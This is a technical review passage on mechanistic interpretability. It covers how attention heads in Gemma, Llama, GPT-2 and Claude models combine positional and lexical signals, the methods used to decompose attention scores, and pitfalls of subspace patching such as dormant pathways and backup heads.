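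Accuracy overstates how complete the circuit is. The correct object's average lead over the alternatives fell from 8.87 to 2.76 logits, so the other heads also contribute to the answer.

A group of 17 of the 38 heads seemed to select where to look. To test this, Oh and Demberg patched only these heads' attention patterns at the final colon. In the pointer test, the counterfactual listed Box S before Box R, so its answer was the first object instead of the second. Patching raised the logit of the rabbit, the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. In the content control, the counterfactual had different objects, but its answer was in the same place. Patching raised the logit of the counterfactual's answer, an egg, by only 0.26.

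The large effect shows that these heads' attention helps determine the answer. The small effect is less informative, because patching the pattern keeps the original values, which contain no information about an egg. A stricter control would measure whether a pattern from a prompt with the answer in the same place raises the logit of "rabbit". The pointer test also can't separate object index from token position, because the first object is at the same token position in both prompts.

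### Binding signals in Gemma and Llama

A pattern patch can't show whether the query, the keys or both contain the information that directs attention. Oh and Demberg therefore averaged the queries at the final colon for each binding ID, and did the same for the keys at the boxes and objects. They used the differences between these averages to change the ID in the query, swap the IDs in the keys, or do both. The order of the boxes determined the IDs, so the IDs could also be object indices.

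They edited the whole group of heads at once in four models. The first number in each cell is the change in the log ratio of attention to the new ID over attention to the original ID. The second is the change in the new object's logit lead over the original object.

| Edit | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28, 0.48 | −0.12, −0.69 | −0.10, 0.21 | 0.17, 1.02 |
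| Query | 2.66, 4.25 | 0.26, 0.41 | −0.46, 0.15 | 0.18, 0.83 |
| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08, 3.51 | 0.29, 0.10 | 1.32, 1.03 | 1.20, 2.92 |
| Keys at boxes only | 1.92, 0.04 | −0.33, −0.05 | 2.23, 0.06 | 1.59, −0.02 |
| Keys at objects only | 2.25, 4.35 | 0.87, 0.23 | 0.29, 0.69 | 0.78, 2.70 |
| Query and all keys | −0.12, 1.57 | −0.04, −0.49 | 1.69, 0.95 | 0.98, 1.05 |

The results in Gemma-2-9B are consistent with a head that matches queries to keys. Changing the query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14, swapping the keys had a similar effect, and doing both canceled the change. The ID that received the most attention switched in 47 percent of cases after the query edit, 31 percent after the key edit and 12 percent after both, compared with 6 percent after an edit in a random direction.

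In the Llama models, swapping the keys moved attention but changing the query didn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query edit had no more effect than an edit in a random direction. A head that attends more to certain keys whatever the query contains would produce this pattern.

Oh and Demberg describe this as a difference between model families, but the evidence for Gemma comes mainly from one model. The effects in Gemma-3-12B were weak, and the query edit switched the most attended ID in 4 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a random direction.

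Editing the boxes' keys moved attention strongly in three models but hardly changed the answer in any of them, which is why attention and the answer need separate measurements. A head that attends to a box's letter doesn't retrieve the object inside. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the shift in attention came from the boxes' keys.

For a single head with one token per ID, the combined effect of patching queries and keys on attention should equal the key effect minus the query effect. This predicts −0.58, 0.03, 1.78 and 1.02 for the four models, and Oh and Demberg measured −0.12, −0.04, 1.69 and 0.98. The lack of cancellation in Llama therefore follows from its weak query effect and is not further evidence for it.

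Oh and Demberg leave the cause of the difference to future work and suggest that architecture, size or training data could be responsible. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 71 percent of the questions correctly, but low accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the results were almost the same when Oh and Demberg used only the correctly answered questions.

Llama's heads may have a fixed bias toward one place in the list. In a balanced test, where each ID is the original as often as it is the new one, this bias would cancel out, and the average query and key effects in a single head would have to be equal. The gap between these effects in Llama could mean that the test was unbalanced, that the averages fit the test prompts poorly, or that the edited heads, 20 in one model and 25 in the other, affected one another.

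RoPE could also contribute. Oh and Demberg's attention formula has no separate rotation step, but they don't state whether they edited the vectors before or after rotating them. The query is always at the final colon, while keys with different IDs are at different positions. If they edited rotated vectors, the key edit changed position as well as ID, but the query edit didn't. A head that attends most strongly at a particular distance would then respond only to the key edit, as in Llama. Gemma also uses RoPE, so this explanation works only if Llama's heads depend more on distance than Gemma's. Repeating the edits before rotation, with every pair of IDs in both directions, would test both explanations.

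## Splitting an attention score into components

Copying a whole query or key into a head changes every feature in the vector. If attention moves, we know the vector mattered, but not how much of the score came from the object index and how much from the name. Because the score is a dot product, we can write it as a sum with one term per feature if we know which part of each vector belongs to which feature.

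### The first layer, where the split is exact

In a model with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2 Small, the vector that enters the first layer at token $j$ is the word's embedding plus the position's, $e_j + p_j$. Leaving aside a rescaling step for the moment, a fixed query $q$ gives token $j$ the score

$$\frac{q \cdot W_K e_j}{\sqrt d} + \frac{q \cdot W_K p_j}{\sqrt d}$$

The first term depends only on the word, and the second depends only on the slot. Suppose three slots have position terms of 0, 1 and 2, and the words in them have terms of 2, 0 and 0. The scores are then 2, 1 and 2, which give attention weights of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. If the first and third words swap places, the scores become 0, 1 and 4, and the third slot's weight rises to 0.94. An experimenter can calculate these values from the model's parameters without running the model. The position terms alone give the attention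 pattern the head would have if every slot held the same word.

The rescaling step complicates this. GPT-2 and most later models normalize the residual stream before each attention layer by dividing each token's vector by its length. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) point out in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that features then interfere with one another, because each one affects the length that all of them are divided by. Suppose the position part of a vector has length 3 and the word part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so the position part shrinks to 0.6. If a different word at the same position has a word part of length 6, the whole vector has length 6.7 and the position part shrinks to 0.45, which is a quarter less.

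Menary and colleagues prove that a head avoids this interference only if each feature's part always has the same length and the parts are at right angles. To see how much the interference might matter, they changed the lengths of the vectors by up to 10 percent in models trained to add numbers. A head's attention switched to a different token about 1 percent of the time. They expect trained models to cope with interference on familiar inputs but to have more trouble with unusual combinations of features.

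For a single prompt, the experimenter can keep the split exact by recording the length of each token's vector during the run and dividing both of the token's terms by that length. Predictions for a reordered prompt are then only approximate, because the lengths change. The query's length matters less because it scales all the scores equally, which makes attention sharper or flatter without changing which token receives the most.

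From the second layer on, the split fails for a more basic reason, because earlier layers have added content computed from words and positions together. If an early layer has recorded at "jam" that it is the second item, that information is in neither $e_j$ nor $p_j$. Averaging the keys in each slot over many unrelated texts would recover a position term, but that term would capture only what the texts have in common at that slot. The second item of a list falls in different slots in different texts, so the object index would end up in the content term.

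In RoPE models, even first-layer attention scores don't split exactly into a word component and a distance component. For one pair of dimensions, the score is proportional to $\cos(\varphi + \theta(j-i))$, where the two words determine the angle $\varphi$ and $j-i$ is the distance between them. The cosine depends on the words and the distance jointly, so it can't be written as a sum of one term for each.

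### Contrasting matched and mismatched keys

Lee and colleagues propose contrastive covariance, a method that works at any layer and needs examples instead of known embeddings. The experimenter picks a feature and collects keys that match the query on that feature and keys that don't, keeping everything else the same on average.

Suppose the query and key each have one part for an item's place in the list and one for a name:

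$$q = Q_1 s + Q_2 t, \qquad k = K_1 s' + K_2 t'$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ encode places, $t$ and $t'$ encode names, and the four matrices describe how the head represents them. The matrix $qk^\top$ contains the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, and it has four terms:

$$qk^\top = Q_1 s s'^\top K_1^\top + Q_1 s t'^\top K_2^\top + Q_2 t s'^\top K_1^\top + Q_2 t t'^\top K_2^\top$$

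Let $C^+$ be the average of this matrix over pairs whose places match, and $C^-$ the average over pairs whose places differ. If places and names are independent, average to zero, and the keys' names are distributed in the same way in both sets, then the last three terms have the same average in both and cancel:

$$\Delta C = C^+ - C^- = Q_1\big(\mathbb{E}[ss^\top] - \mathbb{E}[ss'^\top \mid s' \neq s]\big)K_1^\top$$

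Only the place is left. As a small example, let there be two places and two names, each coded as −1 or 1, with $q = (3s, t)$ and $k = (s', 2t')$. Then

$$C^+ = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^- = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference isolates the first coordinate, where this head compares places. The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to 6, so the dot product is 6 higher on average when the places match.

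In a real head, the feature rarely lies along a single coordinate, so Lee and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$. This splits the matrix into pieces. Each piece pairs a query direction (a column of $U$) with a key direction (a column of $V$) and has a strength, its singular value. They define the feature's rank as the number of pieces needed to reach 99 percent of the sum of the squared strengths. With strengths of 10, 5 and 0.5, the first two pieces reach 99.8 percent, so the rank is 2.

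To test whether the head uses these directions, they exchange the coordinates of two keys along them. With the retained columns of $V$ and $P = VV^\top$, the new keys are

$$\tilde k_a = k_a + P(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde k_b = k_b + P(k_a - k_b)$$

The query and the rest of each key stay the same. Suppose the correct word's score is higher than another word's by 2 because of its place and by 3 because of its name. The last column of the table gives the correct word's attention weight if these two words are the only candidates.

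| Coordinates exchanged | Lead of the correct word | Weight of the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.99 |
| Place | 1 | 0.73 |
| Name | −1 | 0.27 |
| Both | −5 | 0.01 |

In a head that adds two matches, each exchange alone should therefore move some of the attention, and both together should move nearly all of it. If the two sets of directions are at right angles, the changes in the lead from the separate exchanges (4 and 6) must add up to the change from exchanging both (10). A mismatch would mean that the two sets overlap.

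### Tests on heads with known features

Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on artificial data in which they had planted the features. Each input had 16 vectors, each built from two hidden variables, one of ten labels, and noise. A separate query vector encoded the two variables of one target, using different matrices. The head had to find the target and output its label. It was right 99 percent of the time in most settings and about 85 percent in one.

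As long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the number of dimensions each one used. For a variable made of three yes-or-no values, the queries and keys formed the eight corners of a cube when projected onto the recovered directions, with matching queries and keys at the same corners. On 51,200 test inputs, swapping the coordinates for both variables moved all the attention from the target to the chosen alternative. Swapping coordinates along the same number of random directions moved much less.

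The random control stops being useful when the features take up nearly all of the head's dimensions, because a random exchange then replaces almost the entire key. Lee and colleagues found that the control had a larger effect in those settings.

The artificial data also showed limits of the method. When the two variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in shared directions, which researchers call superposition, and the recovered directions no longer corresponded to one variable each. A head may also split what an experimenter defines as one feature into several. When heads trained on continuous variables had more dimensions than they needed, they represented the coordinates of a single variable as separate features, because the coordinates varied independently.

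### Place and name in the same head

For language models, Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, each with a description of nine objects in lettered boxes and a question about which box held one of them. They took the query from the last token and the keys from the box letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, nine heads attended to the correct box in at least 30 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent expected from guessing.

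To isolate the effect of the object's name, they copied each prompt and replaced the name in both the list and the question, for example "jam" with "pen". The query came from the original prompt. The matched key came from the box letter in the original, and the mismatched key came from the same letter in the copy. Apart from the object's name, the two keys share their position, letter and wording.

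The contrast for place is harder to separate from the effect of the object's name, because the box in the matching place also holds the right object. Lee and colleagues therefore asked about the same object in every prompt and shuffled the list. This keeps the name's contribution constant, so it can add at most one false direction to those for place. They also tested the result on questions about other objects, where a direction specific to one name should help little.

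Place usually had a rank of 2 or 3, and name had a rank of 9 or 10. Together they take up about a tenth of the head's 128 dimensions. If the head gave each of the nine places its own equally strong direction, the rank for place would be 8. The lower rank suggests that the places share a few dimensions, which fits Zhou's finding that the addresses of later facts lie close together.

On 1,000 test prompts, exchanging the coordinates for either place or name moved some of the attention to another box. Exchanging both moved most of it, and random directions had a negligible effect. Lee and colleagues also ran the exchanges on Qwen 3 4B but present those results only as graphs.

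The exchanges change only the keys of one head, so they are better evidence that a single head combines signals than the residual stream patches of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. But they measure attention rather than the model's answer, so they don't show how much each head's mixture of signals matters to the output.

The claim that the "place" directions encode an object index is also less certain. If the facts are all the same length, the index can't be separated from token position. Lee and colleagues and Oh and Demberg give formulas that don't show whether they took the vectors before or after rotation. Estimating the directions before rotation, from lists with filler of varying length, would settle both questions.

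### Filter heads and categories

The same method can measure a match on meaning. *LLMs Process Lists with General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that pick out the list items in a requested category. If the list mixes fruits with vehicles and the prompt asks for fruits, a filter head attends to the fruits.

Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts. Each listed at least five items per category and ended with a request for one category. They chose the three heads that gave the requested items the most attention relative to the other items. For each category, they defined the matched keys as the items that belonged to it and the mismatched keys as all the others.

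For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, $\Delta C$ had rank 1 every time. Lee and colleagues call this interesting, but the design makes it likely. All the prompts for one category ask for the same thing, so their queries are nearly the same. If the query is always close to an average $\bar q$, then

$$\Delta C \approx \bar q\,(\bar k^+ - \bar k^-)^\top$$

where $\bar k^+$ and $\bar k^-$ are the average matched and mismatched keys. A matrix of this form has rank 1 however many dimensions the head uses for the category.

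When Lee and colleagues projected queries and keys onto the five directions, each category's queries lined up with its keys. With 13 categories, related ones formed neighboring clusters, such as countries next to cities and animals next to birds. So the head encodes how similar categories are in meaning, not just which category a token belongs to.

In 1,000 test prompts, swapping the five coordinates between an item from the requested category and one from another category shifted attention from the first item to the second. The shift was far larger than with five random directions, but some attention stayed on the first item. The heads must therefore also use information outside the five directions.

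### Working out the shares for one prompt

Exchanges show that a feature matters on average. To find its share of a particular score, Lee and colleagues split the query. With $P_{\text{order}}$ and $P_{\text{lex}}$ as the projections onto the query directions for place and name, they compute

$$q_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\,q, \qquad q_{\text{lex}} = P_{\text{lex}}(q - q_{\text{order}}), \qquad q_\perp = q - q_{\text{order}} - q_{\text{lex}}$$

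The three parts add up to $q$. Each part's contribution to the score is its dot product with a key, divided by $\sqrt d$, so the contributions add up to the full score. Suppose a head at the question mark of "What does Joe love?" gives the following values for our three foods.

| | ale | jam | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lexical identity | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
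| Full score | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| Score without the lexical part | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight without the lexical part | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The head attends most to "jam", but without the lexical part it would attend most to "ale", the wrong food, because the order part favors it. If we remove the order part instead, the scores are 0.5, 3.5 and 0.5, and the weight of "jam" rises to 0.91. The attention pattern alone would not show that the two parts favor different foods. Lee and colleagues show a real prompt in which the order part wrongly favors one box and the lexical part wrongly favors another.

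Differences between keys' scores are a better measure here than percentages of the full score, which would be misleading. The remainder makes up a fifth of the score for "ale" and all of the score for "pie", but it does not affect attention because it is the same for every key. The score for "jam" is 2 higher than the score for "ale", with order contributing −1 and the name 3. It is 4 higher than the score for "pie", with order contributing 1 and the name 3. The name therefore accounts for 150 percent of the first difference and 75 percent of the second, so experimenters should always state which keys they are comparing.

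### Where the shares become unreliable

The method can only find features chosen in advance. Lee and colleagues tested place and name but not the reflexive pointer, so any pointer signal would mostly end up in the remainder. This probably matters little in their prompts, because the box comes last in its fact, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely mainly on the name in that case. For questions such as "Who loves jam?", the pointer would need its own contrast.

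If the directions for two features overlap, their shares of the attention score depend on which feature the experimenter removes first. For example, suppose the order direction is (1, 0), the lexical direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the query and key are both (1, 1), so their dot product is 2.

| Removed first | Order | Lexical identity | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1.00 | 1.12 | −0.12 |
| Lexical identity | 0.16 | 1.96 | −0.12 |

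The order part accounts for half of the score or less than a tenth of it, depending on which part is removed first, a choice that has nothing to do with the head. Lee and colleagues removed order first because it had the lower rank. Computing the shares both ways gives a range, and if the range is wide, the data don't determine the shares.

Overlap can also be a sign that a head responds only when both features are present. Suppose earlier layers mark the key at "jam" with a component that stands for "second and Joe's" together. The mismatched keys in both the order contrast and the lexical contrast lack this component, so it appears in both sets of directions. The head's response would therefore look like two overlapping features.

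Rank also affects the comparison. In a head with 128 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 8 percent of a vector's squared length, and three contain 2 percent. In Lee and colleagues' example, the head seems to rely more on the name than on order, but they note that this may be because the name has a higher rank. Random subspaces of the same rank give the share to expect by chance.

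The tests on artificial data suggest that superposition is mainly a problem when a head runs out of dimensions. Place and name together need only about 12 of the head's 128 dimensions, but the head may use the others for features that these prompts never vary. An exchange could then disturb some of those features.

A large remainder, meaning the part of the score that the named features don't account for, needs an explanation only if it differs between keys. It may contain a pointer, a preference for nearby tokens or a fixed bias toward certain words. If the remainder contributes more than the named features to the top-scoring token's lead, the experimenter has not yet explained why the head attends to that token.

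### Methods that don't need a chosen feature

Other methods split the score without a contrast between prompts, but each needs something else in its place.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | A chosen feature and prompts that isolate it | A few query and key directions for the feature | Features nobody thought to test |
| Sparse-autoencoder attribution | A trained autoencoder | A ranked list of labeled feature pairs for one query and key | Reconstruction error and competition between keys |
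| Singular vectors | The head's weights and one run of the model | Pairs of directions without labels | What each pair means |
| Rule extraction | Autoencoders before and after the head | Word patterns that promote or suppress an output | Scores that depend on several features at once |

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write each residual stream vector as a sum of a few features, a constant (the bias) and an error. Substituting the sums for the query and key positions into the dot product that gives the attention score produces one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for the biases and errors. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contribute most to the score.

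One clear case of a head adding two kinds of match comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which the model completed with "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" interacted with a key feature for "token after Mary", which is a lexical match. Independently, a query feature for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with the same feature in the key, which is a semantic match. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt", were weak.

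Kamath and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the prompt with "Aunt Sally". They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where a chosen set of heads used it to compute attention. Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing roughly 3 to 10 percent of the heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

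In multiple-choice questions, some of Haiku's heads tended to attend to anything marked as a correct answer, and this tendency grew stronger when the prompt called for a choice. Lieberum and colleagues had found no such fixed preference in Chinchilla's Correct Letter heads. The two results don't conflict, because Chinchilla's heads attend to the option letters, whereas Haiku's attend to the answer itself, which can carry a mark for correctness.

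This method has a serious gap for questions about position in RoPE models, because no feature of the residual stream represents the rotation. Kamath and colleagues say that the method can be extended to RoPE. However, they left position out of their analysis of "Aunt Sally", even though attending to the most recent of several aunts might require it. Each list of terms also explains only one score, so finding out why another token received less attention means inspecting that token's terms by hand.

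Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, study a method that needs no autoencoder. It decomposes the head's weights instead of a covariance. With $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, the unscaled score is

$$x_i^\top \Omega\, x_j = \sum_m \sigma_m (u_m \cdot x_i)(v_m \cdot x_j)$$

where $u_m$ and $v_m$ are the singular vectors of $\Omega$ and $\sigma_m$ its singular values. If the singular vectors line up with features, each term is a match between two features. Nothing in the algebra guarantees this, so Franco and colleagues asked when it happens.

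Franco and colleagues trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with an attention head that had to detect one particular pair of features. The head's matrix had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, the features in all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors. They proved that for a single pair, the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the singular vectors are versions of the features corrected for their correlations.

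If alignment holds, a few terms should make up most of a score, and Franco and colleagues report evidence of this in GPT-2 and Pythia. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had earlier used the same property to trace parts of GPT-2's circuit for repeated names, and uncovered details about redundant paths. A score with few large terms is consistent with alignment but does not show what any term encodes. To learn that, an experimenter would still have to change the place or the name in the prompt and see which terms change. In a RoPE model, the matrix between $x_i$ and $x_j$ also includes the rotation, so its singular vectors can vary with the distance between the tokens.

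In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) aim for rules that hold across texts. They looked for pairs of features that explain when a feature of a head's output activates in GPT-2 Small. In one rule, the output feature activates when the current token is "then" and "If" appears earlier in the text. For most output features, about 100 such rules gave a good description, but the fit was generally worse in higher layers.

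Friedman and colleagues also found rules that depend on a word being absent. One feature in the first layer activates at the end of web addresses, unless "twitter" appears in the text and draws attention away. Such a rule comes from competition between keys, so it can't be found by listing the terms for a single key. However, the rules include only one feature at each token. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a head that links "If" with "then", but less strongly when "If" is much further back. They leave such mixtures of content and position to future work. Rule extraction in its current form is therefore least suited to these hybrid heads, where it matters most how much each component contributes to the score.

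A feature can also lower a token's attention score, whichever method produces the components. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to the item that doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in the same country, though one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. A country's query had an average cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of other cities. Contrastive covariance would still find the directions for such a feature, because singular values are positive whether a feature raises or lowers the score, but the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ would add up to a negative number.

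Components found on a few prompts may also fail to describe the head on other prompts. Luger and colleagues found a head with three unrelated jobs. It connects the two tokens of a year, connects the pieces of a long word, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. For the year 1776, which the model's tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", the attributions paired a feature for the "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. This suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

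## Errors that produce a wrong verdict

A test can give a wrong verdict because the edit changed more than the experimenter intended, or because a rival hypothesis predicts the same result. Other errors hide a real effect, making the head seem unimportant.

### Reordering changes the keys

Even with the query frozen, reordering the prompt changes the keys, because each token's state depends on the tokens before it. In our original prompt, only Ann's fact comes before "Joe loves jam." Swapping the second and third facts puts Pete's fact before it too, so the key at "jam" can then contain information about Pete.

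When testing for an object index, the experimenter wants to measure this change, because earlier layers have to renumber the facts. But other changes can have the same effect on attention. Suppose each food's key contains the name from the previous fact, and the query matches "jam" because that name is "Ann". After the swap, Pete's fact follows Ann's, so the head attends to "pie", as it would if it matched on "second". Keeping the original order and replacing the first fact with "Tim loves tea." distinguishes the two kinds of match. A head that matches by index still attends to "jam", while a head that matches on "Ann" has no match.

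To measure how much the changed keys matter, the experimenter can copy the original keys at the swapped facts into the reordered run before rotation is applied. Suppose "jam" scores 4 in the original order and 1.5 in the new order, but 3.5 in the new order with its original key. The new position then accounts for 0.5 of the 2.5-point drop, and the changed key for the other 2.

"Ale" comes before both swapped facts, so its key before rotation must be the same in both runs. If it isn't, the code has a mistake. A food that comes after the swapped facts gets a different key even though it hasn't moved, so "ale" is the safer baseline for comparing scores.

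### Averages that look like hybrids

An apparent hybrid may be the average of an index head and a name head. Multiplying the effects of index and name before averaging shows whether it is. The test uses a list that begins with two facts about ale and tea, and swaps the two facts after them while keeping the query frozen. For each head and prompt, the product is the index-selected food's lead over "ale" times the name-selected food's lead over "tea".

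| Heads | Average lead from index | Average lead from name | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hybrid heads, each with leads of 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| One index head (6 and 0), one name head (0 and 6) | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The two leads need different baselines because random variation in the score of a shared baseline would affect both leads and raise the product.

An experimenter has to sort the prompts to catch a head that switches between two ways of matching tokens from one prompt to the next. Li and colleagues tested their sorting method on a similar problem with a known solution. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between input tokens and each is true half of the time. In about 78 percent of cases, patching one place in the network gave the result expected if the final answer were stored there. An experimenter could mistake what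 is stored there for a noisy copy of the answer.

Sorting the inputs showed that the hypothesis worked when "A and B" had the same truth value in both inputs and often failed when it didn't. The location stored only C. The score was still high because a patch that copies only C always gives the expected answer when the two values of "A and B" match, and gives it half of the time when they differ. They differ in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of pairs, so the expected score is 5/8 + 1/2 × 3/8 = 13/16, or about 81 percent.

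### Patches that create states the model never produces

When an experimenter patches a whole vector, the model did produce that vector, though on another prompt. A subspace patch combines parts of two vectors, and the combination may be a state that no prompt would produce. With $h$ for the original state, $h'$ for the counterfactual one and $v$ for a direction of length 1, the patched state is

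$$\tilde h = h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output ignores the first unit, and the second is always zero, so normally only the third determines the output. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5.

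| State | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Counterfactual | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit patched | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit patched | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patched along the sum of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces the counterfactual answer without changing the third unit. The first unit differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call the second unit dormant, because it never varies but would affect the output if it did. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the first unit to push the second away from zero.

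The value along the patched direction always looks normal because it comes from a real run. The experimenter has to check the part that later components use, which here is the second unit. Its value is 2 after the patch but 0 on every real input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task in which Mary and John go to the store. They used distributed alignment search to train a single direction to carry the order of the two names. They did this at the last token, both inside the feed-forward network of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The feed-forward network's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later component, so for that test they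 removed the part of the trained direction that has no effect on the name movers' queries.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead and how often it switched the answer. A reduction above 100 percent means the other name led on average.

| Patch | Feed-forward: lead reduced | Feed-forward: answers switched | Residual stream: lead reduced | Residual stream: answers switched |
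|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Trained direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward network, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and patching the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, patching the whole activation should have reduced that lead.

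Testing on sentences with different names, objects and templates from the training sentences did not expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

### The reply to the dormant-pathway argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test can rule out a correct explanation. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal in the small network. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 percent of the full effect.

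The 20 percent figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the failure worse, but this calculation shows the opposite. The misleading direction also gives 5, however, so rescaling doesn't make the test work. Because the network has only one output, removing the ignored part from either direction leaves the same line. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones, and that evidence has to come from GPT-2.

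They are right, more generally, that the states a network produces can vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, and that a direction describing a real feature may include some of this variation. An ignored part is therefore not in itself evidence of an error. Patching the whole activation avoids the issue because it doesn't split the vector.

The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues think the patch failed to find anything because it switched only 4.2 percent of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent right. They add that the correct name's lead can fall by half while its probability only drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with an effect of this size would reverse the answer. The patch did have a substantial effect, even though it rarely switched the answer.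 The model's average lead in this task is about 3.5 logits, so a reduction of 46.7 percent lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1.

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to replace one fact with another, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so the direction might only encode "give the other answer". This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names.

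The two groups agree on where GPT-2 keeps the order of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction they found in the residual stream after layer 8 switched 70 percent of answers, but the one in the feed-forward network switched only 4 percent. The groups disagree mainly about what to call a direction that switches answers but isn't part of the normal computation.

In tests on a single head, a direction trained to change the answer can include a dormant part. The average difference between two sets of natural keys contains little of it, because a dormant part hardly varies between prompts. With either method, the experimenter should compare the effects of patching the whole key, the chosen direction, and that direction without the part that doesn't affect the key's dot product with the head's queries.

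### Backup heads and shared signals

Makelov and colleagues note that even patching whole components is prone to false negatives because of backup heads. Suppose a head contributes 3 to a lead of 5, and backup heads add 2.5 when that head is removed. The lead falls only to 4.5, so the head seems to supply a tenth of the lead when it supplies three fifths.

When later heads compensate for a patched head, the patched head's attention typically moves a great deal while the answer barely changes. The experimenter can check for this by repeating the patch with all later heads frozen at their original outputs. If the lead now falls to 2, the missing 2.5 came from compensation. Freezing puts the model in an artificial state, so this run measures the head's direct effect rather than what the whole model would do without it.

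An experimenter who counts only switched answers can also miss a real effect when several heads share a signal. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name order on each head of layer 8 separately, and no single head switched any answers. They then trained it on all the heads but one, and the success rate fell most when they left out head 6 or head 10, both of which Wang and colleagues had identified. Yet the success rate was zero with head 6 alone and less than 20 percent with the two together.

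Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across all the heads, but a score of zero isn't enough to support this. Suppose patching any one of three heads takes 1.5 off the original answer's lead of 3.5. Patching one head leaves a lead of 2 and patching two leaves 0.5, so the answer switches only when the experimenter patches all three. Recording the change in the lead would distinguish each of these heads from a head that has no effect.

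### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

To compare a network with a hypothesis, the experimenter must specify which part of a hidden state corresponds to a variable such as "the fact's place in the list". An alignment map does this by converting the state into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. The experimenter swaps those coordinates between two runs and converts the result back. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation.

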